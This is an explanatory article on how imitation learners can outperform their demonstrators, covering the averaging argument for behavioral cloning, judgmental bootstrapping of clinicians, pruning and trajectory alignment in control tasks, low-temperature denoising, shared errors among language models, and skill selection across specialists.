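# How imitators come to outperform the demonstrators they learn from

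## What does it mean for an imitator to outperform its teacher?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of a person or another program performing it. The one performing the skill is called the demonstrator or teacher, and many papers use "expert" even when the demonstrator often makes mistakes. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that people are often confused about how an agent trained only to mimic an expert could match or beat that expert. They answer that imitation learning ordinarily isn't designed to achieve this. Yet imitators have beaten their demonstrators more than once. How surprising that is depends on what is being compared and on how far one trusts a short averaging argument that it can never happen.

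### The terms, in one kitchen task

A cook is making pancakes. The batter is wet at first and bubbles a little later. At each of these two stages, the cook either flips the pancake or waits. Flipping it while it is wet ruins it, and waiting once it bubbles burns it. A cook who waits at the wet stage and flips at the bubbling stage gets a good pancake, worth one point.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For instance, a cook's policy might be to wait with probability 90% while the batter is wet and flip with probability 90% once it bubbles. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions, here a batch of ten pancakes. Its return is the total reward collected, so a batch has a return between 0 and 10. The value of a policy is its average return, which can also be counted from a particular moment onward. When a pancake is bubbling,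 flipping is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, counting only the pancake in the pan, so a cook who flips three times out of four has a value of 0.75 at that moment. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same situation, so for this cook flipping has an advantage of +0.25 and waiting has an advantage of −0.75.

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to imitate. The learner trains by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, then acts on its predictions. When there are only a few distinct situations, the predictions can be calculated by counting. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the cloned probability of an action as the number of times the demonstrators took it in a situation, divided by the number of times that situation came up. If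 the records show 40 bubbling pancakes and the demonstrators flipped 30 of them, the clone flips a bubbling pancake with probability 75%. A neural network does roughly the same when there are too many situations to count, and guesses what to do in unrecorded situations from similar recorded ones.

That procedure doesn't use the points. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of records, with the rewards attached, to search for a policy with a higher return, also without cooking any new pancakes. A behavioral clone that beats its demonstrators is more puzzling, because its training objective doesn't reward higher returns.

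### Three yardsticks

Suppose three cooks each record four batches.

| Cook | Good pancakes in each batch | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 10, 2, 5, 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 8, 9, 7, 8 | 8 |

The average demonstrator scores 6. Carla, the best demonstrator, averages 8. The best single demonstration is a 10 by Ben, who had one very good day but is no better than Ana on average. A learner that averages 7 outperforms the average demonstrator, and also Ana and Ben individually, but it is still worse than Carla and even further below Ben's perfect batch of pancakes.

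Published claims of beating the demonstrator use all three of these. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) requires the learner to exceed the average return of the demonstrations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, require it to earn more reward on average than the best demonstrator does, which they call transcendence. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, compare their learner with the best single demonstration. They had almost no choice in their simulated running tasks, where the demonstrators were successive snapshots of one program in training. Each snapshot supplied only one trajectory, so its recorded average and its best demonstration were the same number.

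The best single demonstration is always the hardest of the three to beat on recorded scores, since a maximum cannot be lower than an average. It is also the least stable. If Ben records a hundred more batches, his best will probably still be 10, but in a task without a top score, the record tends to rise with more attempts even if nobody becomes more skilled. So "twice the best demonstration" is a stronger claim when there are many noisy demonstrations than when there are a few similar ones.

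All three measures also depend on arbitrary choices in how the return is defined. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained clones on recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. With a limit of 25 seconds, clones of 100 demonstrations by two experienced operators succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 35% for clones of 100 demonstrations by two inexperienced operators. When the limit was extended to 100 seconds, the same clones succeeded in 57% and 52% of attempts. Most of the apparent difference in competence was slowness that the clones had learned from the demonstrations.

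### The averaging argument for a single decision

In a simplified cooking task, a cook looks at the pan once and makes one choice, which is either right or wrong. One cook is right 60% of the time and another 80%, and each supplies a hundred recorded decisions. The pool then holds 140 right decisions out of 200, so a learner that copies it exactly is right 70% of the time. This matches the average demonstrator, and is ten percentage points better than the weaker cook and ten worse than the stronger one.

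Training penalizes a learner for being right more often than its data. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the action the demonstrator took. For a learner that cannot tell the two cooks' decisions apart, the loss is lowest, at about 0.611, when it puts 70% on the right action and so errs as often as its data. Putting 80% on the right action raises the loss to 0.639, and always being right makes it infinite, because the learner would have given zero probability to 60 recorded mistakes.

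Zhang and colleagues prove the general statement in two lines. With k equally sampled demonstrators, the policy that minimizes the loss is the plain average of their action probabilities in each situation. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the copy's reward R is the average of theirs:

R(copy) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, R_k.

An average cannot exceed its largest member, and it equals it only when all the demonstrators are equally good. (The third yardstick has no use in a one-step task like this one, where any single right answer already has the top score.)

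### The same argument over many steps

Most tasks worth imitating take more than one step, and the proof does not carry over to them unchanged. Early actions determine which situations come up later, so a policy's return is no longer linear in its action probabilities. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), a paper on a different problem, notes that in general the average of several policies' values is usually not the value of the averaged policy.

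The pancake example shows how large the discrepancy can be. A careful cook waits on 90% of wet pancakes and flips 90% of bubbling ones. A beginner who has the cues backwards waits on 10% of wet pancakes and flips 10% of bubbling ones. If each makes 100 pancakes, the careful cook gets 90 to the bubbling stage and 81 turn out good, while the beginner gets 10 to that stage and 1 turns out good. Their average success rate is 41%. A policy that averages theirs in each situation waits on half of the wet pancakes and flips half of the bubbling ones, so only 25% of its pancakes turn out good.

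Behavioral cloning instead copies how often the cooks took each action at each stage. Of the 200 wet pancakes in the pool, 100 got a wait, so the clone waits with probability 50%. Of the 100 pancakes that reached the bubbling stage, 82 got a flip, so the clone flips with probability 82%. It therefore waits and then flips 41% of the time, which is again the average of the two cooks. The clone's flipping rate is so high because the careful cook supplied 90 of the 100 bubbling pancakes and so has nine times the beginner's weight at that stage.

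This is a general result, which Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) describe as classic in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. Whenever a data set comes from choosing a demonstrator at random and recording a whole trajectory, the policy cloned from the pooled data visits each situation as often as the demonstrators did on average. In each situation, the clone mixes the demonstrators' policies, weighting each demonstrator by their share of the visits to that situation.

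The clone earns the average return of the demonstrators, each weighted by the share of trajectories they supplied, because it encounters every situation and takes every action as often as the pool did. Clone and pool begin from the same starting states. Suppose that at some step the clone is in every situation as often as the pool was. By construction, it then takes each action there as often as the pool did. The chances of each next situation depend only on the current situation and the action, not on who is acting, so the frequencies also match at the following step, and so on to the end of the trajectory. The expected return is the sum, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often the pair occurs times its reward, so equal frequencies give equal returns.

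Li and colleagues give a full proof and a simple example. One demonstrator always takes the right action and earns a point at each of H steps, while the other never does and earns nothing. If a fraction η of the trajectories comes from the first, the clone is right with probability η at every step and earns ηH points on average. With 20 steps and a quarter of the data from the good demonstrator, it earns 5 points. A larger share of good data raises the score, but it reaches 20 only if none of the data comes from the bad demonstrator.

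A clone can match its demonstrators on average without copying a single demonstrator throughout each attempt. Ghugare and colleagues construct a five-state example in which the clone sometimes travels from one state to another although no demonstrator made that trip. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, also note that the clone visits each situation as often as the demonstrators do on average, but that what follows a given situation and action does not in general match the demonstrators' average. In the kitchen, the careful cook makes eight or more good pancakes in about 70% of batches and the beginner essentially never does. The clone, which sees only the pan and mixes the two habits afresh for each pancake, gets that far in roughly one batch in seventy. It makes as many good pancakes as the two cooks do on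 average, but so rarely makes eight or more in a batch that it compares worse with the best single demonstration than the averages would suggest.

Real clones also learn from limited data, and the known guarantees are then below the average. In the bound that Li and colleagues prove, the extra shortfall grows with the number of situations and the square of the trajectory's length, and is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trajectories. The square arises because mistakes compound. One mistake takes the clone into a situation missing from the data, where it has nothing to copy and makes another. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this compounding in the worst case, even one that can query the demonstrator during training.

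The robot-arm experiments suggest that pooling demonstrations can itself reduce performance. Guo and colleagues also trained clones on half-and-half sets, with 50 demonstrations from the experienced pair and 50 from the inexperienced pair. With the 100-second limit, these clones solved 47%, when one might have expected between 52% and 57%. That is five points lower than clones of the inexperienced pair alone, but the 95% interval runs from one to nine points, so the difference could be small, and it comes from one setting of one task. More consistently across their data, the half-and-half set needed about 13% more demonstrations than one would predict from the two groups' separate values. The cause is unclear. The inexperienced operators' recordings are longer and supplied two thirds of the training sequences, but the effect remained when Guo and colleagues retrained with every demonstration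 drawn equally often.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires exact copying. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner has unlimited data, can represent any policy, and draws actions with exactly the probabilities it has learned. If its behavior departs from those probabilities, its return may differ from the average, and the argument doesn't establish in which direction. In practice, limited data usually lowers the return.

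The data also has to get equal treatment. This is a weaker demand than it sounds, since the demonstrators need not supply equal amounts. If the 80% cook supplies three quarters of the decisions, the copy is right 75% of the time, still short of 80%. What matters is that each demonstrator's share stays the same from one kind of starting situation to the next. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, make this precise for two demonstrators a and b. For an exact copy to beat both, the average over test situations of

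(a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the data − b's share)

must be positive, which is to say that whoever is better in a situation must tend to supply more of the data there. Under equal sampling the second factor is zero everywhere and the condition fails. The careful cook's 90% share of the bubbling pancakes does not break this premise, because the cooks' own earlier actions produced that share and the clone reproduces those actions too. Different starting situations for different cooks would break it.

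Then the learner must have no information about quality, or at least not use it. The records contain no scores, and the learner has no other way to prefer one cook's decisions to another's. The counting formula gives a ruined pancake the same weight as a good one.

Finally, the test has to stay within the situations that the records cover. Zhang and colleagues assume this, and Abreu and colleagues formally require that any input that can occur in the test had some chance of occurring in training. Outside that range, the counting formula is undefined because it would divide by zero. Li and colleagues adopt the convention of guessing uniformly among the available actions in such cases. A neural network's choice there depends on its training, and may be better or worse than the demonstrators' would have been.

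## Did models of people outperform those people before deep learning?

The averaging argument is about a learner that copies its demonstrator exactly, including the demonstrator's tendency to act differently in the same situation on different days. A simpler copy might leave out this inconsistency. In the 1960s, psychologists experimented with such copies of human judges, using only linear regression, and the copies' judgments were often better than the people's.

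### Clinicians and their equations

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed a study in which 29 clinical psychologists read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. Each profile had 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The psychologists rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' diagnoses, about half of which were psychosis and the rest neurosis.

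For each psychologist he fitted a linear equation that predicts the psychologist's rating from the 11 scores. He did not use the diagnoses to fit it, so this is behavioral cloning of a one-step task. The equation always gives the same rating to the same profile, so it cannot reproduce the effects of boredom or a bad night's sleep on the psychologist's ratings. The method is called judgmental bootstrapping and is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics, which is a resampling technique.

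The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 would be useless and 1 perfect. The typical equation reached 0.31, a small gain, while a regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Still, 86% of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. When Goldberg fitted the equations to half of the profiles and tested them on new patients in the other half, 86% were still more accurate than their psychologists. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, 72% were.

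Here each equation has to outperform only the psychologist it models, which is easier than outperforming the best of the 29. The most accurate equation scored 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate psychologist, but it modeled the third most accurate psychologist, and Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without knowing the diagnoses. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical equation, and fitting an equation to that average lowered the score to 0.33. Averaging across people is a separate way to remove errors, and it had already removed most of the inconsistency.

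### When the model wins and when the judge does

Goldberg explained his results with the lens model equation, which Tucker had put into its usual form in 1964. It splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. The other terms come from fitting two linear equations to the same cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the judgments.

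- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, meaning how well the best linear equation predicts the truth.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, meaning how well a linear equation predicts the judge.
- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high when the judge weighs the cues about as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations miss. It is positive when the judge knows something true that a linear equation in these cues leaves out.

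The model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no knowledge outside the linear equation, so its accuracy is simply G × Rₑ.

Suppose a loan officer predicts repayment from a few figures about each applicant, with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0. The officer's predictions correlate with actual repayment at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the model's at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The officer would do as well as the model by applying the same rule every time.

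Now suppose that the officer also notices something useful that isn't in the figures, or knows that two of them matter only in combination. Then C is above zero and the second half of the formula adds to the officer's score, but not to the model's. The officer wins when

C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²) > G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ).

With these numbers, the right side is 0.126, so C must exceed about 0.29 for the officer to outperform the model. At C = 0.4, the officer scores about 0.675, and replacing the officer with the model would be a mistake.

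Goldberg's typical psychologist had G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. With those averages, C would have had to be about 0.13 for the psychologist to match the model. So the psychologists knew something that the models of them left out, but it added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rₛ. A judge who applies a complicated rule identically every time will also have a low Rₛ, because a linear equation predicts that judge badly. If the complicated part of the rule is wrong, the model gains accuracy by leaving it out, even though the judge's decisions contained no randomness to remove. This may have mattered in Goldberg's study, because his clinicians believed that psychosis shows up in patterns across the scores, which a weighted sum would miss.

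A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person even when the correct rule is nonlinear. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who taught people a nonlinear rule about size, shape and color through repeated trials with feedback. By the end, one subject's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers, compared with 0.89 for a linear model of those judgments.

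### How far the result generalizes

Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) combined the mathematics of bootstrapping with results from many studies and concluded that it slightly improves judgments under almost any realistic conditions. If so, people can use it without first testing its accuracy where nobody has records of the correct answers, which is where it would be most useful.

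*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, is the largest collection of evidence, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, the judges' correlation with the truth was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. (The published version, from 2008, covers a somewhat different set of 249 environments.) The models' advantage was larger when the environment was more predictable and the judges less consistent, as the equation implies. It was smaller when judges had expertise or a chance to learn the task, and when they had to find the cues themselves rather than being given them by the experimenter.

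These averages probably make the models look better than they are. About four fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, many built so that there was nothing to know beyond the linear rule. Karelaia and Hogarth also set C to zero where an experimental paper didn't report it. They calculated the models' accuracy from the fitted statistics, and they acknowledge that a real test requires new cases.

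*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resemble real decisions and in which the judges got no feedback. Across 52 tasks, the average gain was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so this analysis doesn't clearly show that modeling an expert helps. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks in the models' favor, but their list of results, given to two decimals, has 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses.

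Some models lost to the people they modelled by more than a trivial amount. When clinicians estimated people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, their models did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 and 0.17. Polygraph interpreters beat their models by 0.06. Models of weather forecasters predicting temperature and rain did as well as the forecasters. "Almost any realistic conditions" therefore seems to me too strong a description of expert judgment, though the average difference still favours the model.

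Bootstrapping cannot repair a judge's poor weighting of the cues. In a graduate admissions study that Dawes published in 1971, a committee's ratings of 111 applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of 0.06 for the model of the committee, which puts its correlation at about 0.25. But Dawes's later paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that giving equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college produced a correlation of 0.48. Most of the committee's shortfall came from its poor weighting, which a faithful model of the committee reproduces. In the lens model equation, this poor weighting appears as a low G, which the judge and the model share.

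The equal-weights result also raises doubts about why bootstrapping works. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) went further and claimed that even random linear models are superior to real judges. If that holds widely, a model outperforming its judge isn't good evidence that it has extracted the judge's wisdom. The model may do better largely because it adds up sensible cues consistently, with the judge needed mainly to say which cues matter and in which direction.

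### The clean-up effect

All of these judges made one decision at a time. In control tasks, an inconsistent operator also has to correct the results of earlier slips. In *Cognitive Models from Subcognitive Skills* (1990), the British artificial intelligence pioneer Donald Michie, with Bain and Hayes-Michie, recorded people balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart and used the recordings to induce rules for pushing the cart. The rules balanced the pole more steadily than the people had, which Michie called the clean-up effect.

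*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied the same approach to a flight simulator. Three people each flew a set course 30 times, from takeoff through several turns to a landing. The learning program C4.5 then built a decision tree for each control at each stage of the flight. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the plane is above a certain height. The resulting autopilot flew the course smoothly. Sammut and colleagues suggested that the smoothness came from pruning, in which C4.5 deletes branches that account for only a few records. A pilot's lapses and hasty corrections tend to fall in such branches.

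Suppose 40 records end up at the same place in a tree, and the pilot pulled back on the stick in 36 of them and pushed forward by mistake in the other four. An unpruned tree might separate out the four mistakes by an accidental difference, say in airspeed, and then repeat the mistake whenever that airspeed came up. A pruned tree uses the most common action for the whole group, so it always pulls back, whereas the exact clone in the averaging argument would push forward 10% of the time.

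If the pilot had been wrong in 36 of the 40 cases, the same pruning would have made the autopilot wrong every time. So the clean-up effect depends on a demonstrator who is usually right and a tree whose questions group together situations that call for the same action. The evidence is also weaker than for the clinicians, because it concerns steadiness rather than success. An autopilot that flies one course smoothly may still fail when the wind or the starting position changes.

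### Recovering the intended flight

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, worked on the harder control problem of flying aerobatics with a real remote-controlled helicopter. Even their expert pilot could not fly a manoeuvre perfectly. Each attempt deviated from the intended path in a different way, so a controller that tracked any single attempt would have reproduced its errors.

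Averaging the attempts second by second doesn't work, because the pilot flies some parts faster on one attempt than on another. Suppose the pilot means to climb to 20 meters and then immediately descend, both at 5 meters per second. On one attempt the helicopter peaks after four seconds and on another after six. At the fourth second the heights are 20 and 10 meters, at the fifth 15 and 15, and at the sixth 10 and 20. The average stays at 15 meters throughout, which matches neither flight nor what the pilot intended.

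Coates and colleagues therefore treated the intended path as unknown and each demonstration as a noisy copy of it with uneven timing. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at the timing and estimates the path that best explains all the demonstrations, given roughly how a helicopter can move. It then adjusts the timing of each demonstration to fit that path better, and repeats the two steps until the path and timing settle. In the invented example, the two peaks line up and the estimated path reaches the full 20 meters.

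This removes errors that vary between attempts. It would not remove an error that the pilot makes in the same direction every time, so the method also accepts prior knowledge about the manoeuvre, for instance that a flip should stay in one place. The aligned recordings also showed how the real helicopter departed from a simple physical model at each point of the manoeuvre, and the controller corrected for those differences to follow the path closely.

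Coates and colleagues report that the autonomous helicopter flew better than the pilot's demonstrations in all cases. It performed the first autonomous loops and tic-tocs, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, and it flew a complete airshow. Loops have no standard score, so the comparison is based on the flown paths, and the improvement is harder to quantify than it was for Goldberg's equations.

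Like the clinicians' equations and Michie's rules, the helicopter outperformed its demonstrator by leaving out the demonstrator's variation. The regression and the pruned tree left it out because they were too simple to represent most of it. Coates and colleagues instead represented the variation explicitly, as deviations from a path the pilot was trying to fly, and then discarded it. This requires more assumptions, above all that every recording is an attempt to fly the same path, but it can produce a flight that the pilot never managed. The algorithm still learns only a path for one manoeuvre, not a reward function, which could also rank paths that nobody had tried to fly.

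## How can copying error-prone people remove their errors?

Unlike a regression or a pruned tree, a large neural network can learn how often people make each mistake. But it doesn't have to choose its actions with those probabilities. If it learns that people play one chess move 40% of the time and six others 10% of the time each, it can play the first move every time. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is enough to beat every demonstrator.

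### Four propositions

Their setting is the single decision of the averaging argument, in which each of k demonstrators is equally likely to supply the recorded action in every situation. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that demonstrator i takes action y in situation x, the records follow the mixture

f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k.

The learner never sees the rewards, and it transcends if it earns more on average than the best demonstrator.

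Proposition 1 is the averaging argument, which rules out transcendence for an exact copy of this mixture.

Proposition 2 concerns temperature, a setting τ that sharpens or flattens the learned probabilities before the program draws an action. As τ falls toward zero, the program takes the likeliest action more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that the copy outscores the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always taking the likeliest action would outscore that demonstrator. Expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so as the probabilities approach those of the always-likeliest policy, the reward approaches that policy's reward. If this limit is strictly above the best demonstrator's score, the copy also exceeds that score once the temperature is low enough. The converse holds because the claim includes temperature zero, where the copy always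 takes the likeliest action.

Zhang and colleagues apply the softmax function to the probabilities themselves, which makes the new probability of an action proportional to exp(p/τ). Language models normally divide the logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities) by τ, which makes the new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). In the chess example, the usual formula leaves the favorite move at 40% when τ = 1, while the paper's formula lowers it to 18%. Under both formulas, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1 as τ approaches zero, which is all that the proof requires. The figures below use the usual formula.

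Proposition 3 shows that an imitator can outperform even a single demonstrator. The demonstrator takes the right action, except that with probability ρ they pick at random from all n actions. Each wrong action then has probability ρ/n and the right one has ρ/n + 1 − ρ, so the right action is the most likely for any ρ below 1. With ten actions and ρ = 0.9, the demonstrator is right only 19% of the time, but makes each particular mistake only 9% of the time. A perfect copy at temperature zero always takes the most likely action, so it is always right.

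In Proposition 4, the k demonstrators are specialists who always take the right action in their own field and guess at random in all others. In any situation, one demonstrator knows the right action and the other k − 1 guess. With ten demonstrators and five possible actions, the right action gets 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/5 = 28% of the records and each wrong action gets 18%. An imitator that takes the most likely action is again always right. No demonstrator can match that if the test covers at least two fields.

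That proof relies heavily on unlimited data, because the right action's share of the records exceeds each wrong action's by only 1/k. With a hundred such specialists, the right action would have 20.8% of the records and each wrong one 19.8%, and the learner would need thousands of recorded answers to the same question to tell them apart reliably. A network that generalizes across similar questions could need fewer, but the proposition doesn't cover that.

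Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the demonstrators. This is a good description, except that the copy averages the demonstrators' probabilities instead of counting their favorite actions. In a case they diagram, one demonstrator takes a wrong action on the left 60% of the time and the correct action in the middle 40% of the time. Another takes the correct action 40% of the time and a different wrong action, on the right, 60% of the time. If each voted for its most frequent action, the two wrong actions would tie. The demonstrators' averaged probabilities are 30% for left, 40% for middle and 30% for right, so low temperature selects the correct action even though neither demonstrator favors it. The average contains more information than the votes because it includes each demonstrator's less frequent actions.

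In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, five artificial demonstrators sorted random points into ten classes, each using the true rule with noise added. A linear model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators differed enough and the temperature was low. The main experiments used chess games between people and have their own complications. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing demonstrators' errors, or denoising, is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

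### When the likeliest action is a mistake

All of these proofs make the wrong actions random or otherwise keep the right action in front. Human mistakes often have a favorite. Consider two pools of chess players, each of which finds the best move 40% of the time in some position. In one pool, the errors are scattered evenly over six other moves, at 10% each. In the other, one tempting mistake gets 45% and three further moves get 5% each. An exact copy of each pool finds the best move this often:

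| Temperature | Scattered errors | One tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 36% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The best move's probability becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, with the scattered errors, and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.2025 + 3 × 0.0025), or 43%, with the tempting mistake. Some cooling helps even in the second case, because the best move gains some of the probability that the three rare moves lose. Below about 0.55, further cooling makes the best move less likely and the tempting mistake more likely, until the copy makes the mistake every time.

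The players in the two pools are equally bad, so the demonstrators' error rate doesn't determine whether low temperature will help. That depends on whether their errors fall on different actions or on the same one. Low temperature removes errors that are spread across different actions. But if many demonstrators make the same mistake in the same situation (a shared error), and that mistake is more common than the right action, low temperature makes the imitator repeat it consistently.

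The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority vote can make more errors than its average voter, but never more than twice as many. Suppose three voters each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 22. But if each pair of voters shares 15 errors that the third voter doesn't make, the majority is wrong on 45. It can't do much worse than this, because at least half of the votes must be wrong whenever the majority is. The same reasoning applies to a copy at temperature zero, if each question has one right answer. Whenever a wrong answer is the most likely, the right one has at most half of the probability, so the demonstrators were wrong at least half of the time on that question. Over a whole test, the copy can therefore make at most twice as many errors as the average demonstrator.

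Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical result about voting, has the same weakness. It assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and that jurors err independently. Under those assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, call this result seemingly unrealistic. They argue that independence requires the votes to have no common cause later than the facts of the case. In a real courtroom all the jurors see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors won't help. People who all learned from one textbook are in much the same position.

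### How often do errors coincide?

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch to compare the effects of scattered and shared errors. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In one version of the text, the false solutions contained random errors, with about twelve possible forms per problem. In another, all false solutions to a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule.

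The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of the test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones, choosing the most likely text at each step. Both scores are lower because none of these models ever solved a multi-step arithmetic problem, one of the four problem types. When solutions using the wrong rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, they did so in 90% of pairs.

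Krestnikov first proposed that models favor correct mathematics because it is easier to compress, then withdrew the evidence for this after his own control experiments failed to support it. At 86 million parameters, a model did give the correct solution 59% of the probability against all the possible random errors, where copying the training frequencies would give 50%. Smaller models gave it less than half, yet those trained with random errors still solved 10 to 15 percentage points more problems than those trained with consistent ones. Scatter among the errors could produce such a gap without any preference for truth, as in the chess table, because many wrong answers divide the remaining probability.

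How often errors coincide outside such constructed data is an empirical question, and recent measurements on language models are discouraging. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and collected about 350 answers per model to each question. They split each error into a part common to all of the model's answers to that question and a remainder that varied. The common part accounted for a median of 91% of the variance in errors. If this fraction is ρ, then N answers are worth only

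N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so thirty answers are worth about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question. This is a long way from the single noisy demonstrator of Proposition 3, whose errors all disappear.

Switching to different demonstrators helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had erred at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

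*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example in which shared errors made the majority less accurate than the best individual model. The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A program that copied all 15 models exactly, in equal shares, and then chose the most likely answer would also score 84.3%, below the best model it copied.

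These errors were made by language models, and people's errors may be more varied. But people also share misconceptions, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models trained only to predict text may repeat the factual errors in it. Lowering the temperature does not reduce errors of this kind.

### When the better-informed write more

Abreu and colleagues divide transcendence into three kinds. In skill denoising, all the demonstrators cover the same situations and their errors cancel, as described so far. In skill selection, demonstrators write mostly about what they know, so the better-informed supply more of the data on each topic. In skill generalization, the learner combines what several demonstrators know to answer questions that no demonstrator could answer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already described similar mechanisms,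 calling them noise, specialization and interpolation. He also described two others: better prior assumptions and the use of knowledge that people have but cannot put into words.

Selection works even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, and a test has equal numbers of law and medical questions. Each of them scores 70%. The lawyer wrote 90% of the text on law and the doctor wrote 90% of the text on medicine. On a legal question, an exact copy is right with probability

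0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%,

and the same holds for medicine. The copy scores 86% overall, 16 points more than either person.

This does not contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the answers to every question. If the lawyer and the doctor had written equally about both fields, the copy would have scored 70%. Within a single field the copy is an average of the two, and its 86% is below the specialist's 90%. It outscores both people on the whole test only because neither is a specialist in both fields. Unlike methods that model each demonstrator's ability, the learner does not estimate who is skilled and relies on people's own choices of what to write about.

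Copying works badly when the people who know less about a subject write most of the text on it. If the lawyer had written 90% of the medical text and the doctor 90% of the legal text, the copy would score 54%. Cunningham expects something like this in conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people are sometimes the least accurate.

Lowering the temperature may improve on 86%, depending on the type of error. If the lawyer slips at random on one legal answer in ten, the right answer is always the most likely one, and the copy gets every legal question right at temperature zero. If the lawyer has settled wrong beliefs about a tenth of the law, those beliefs make up 90% of the text on those questions, so the copy repeats them and scores 90%.

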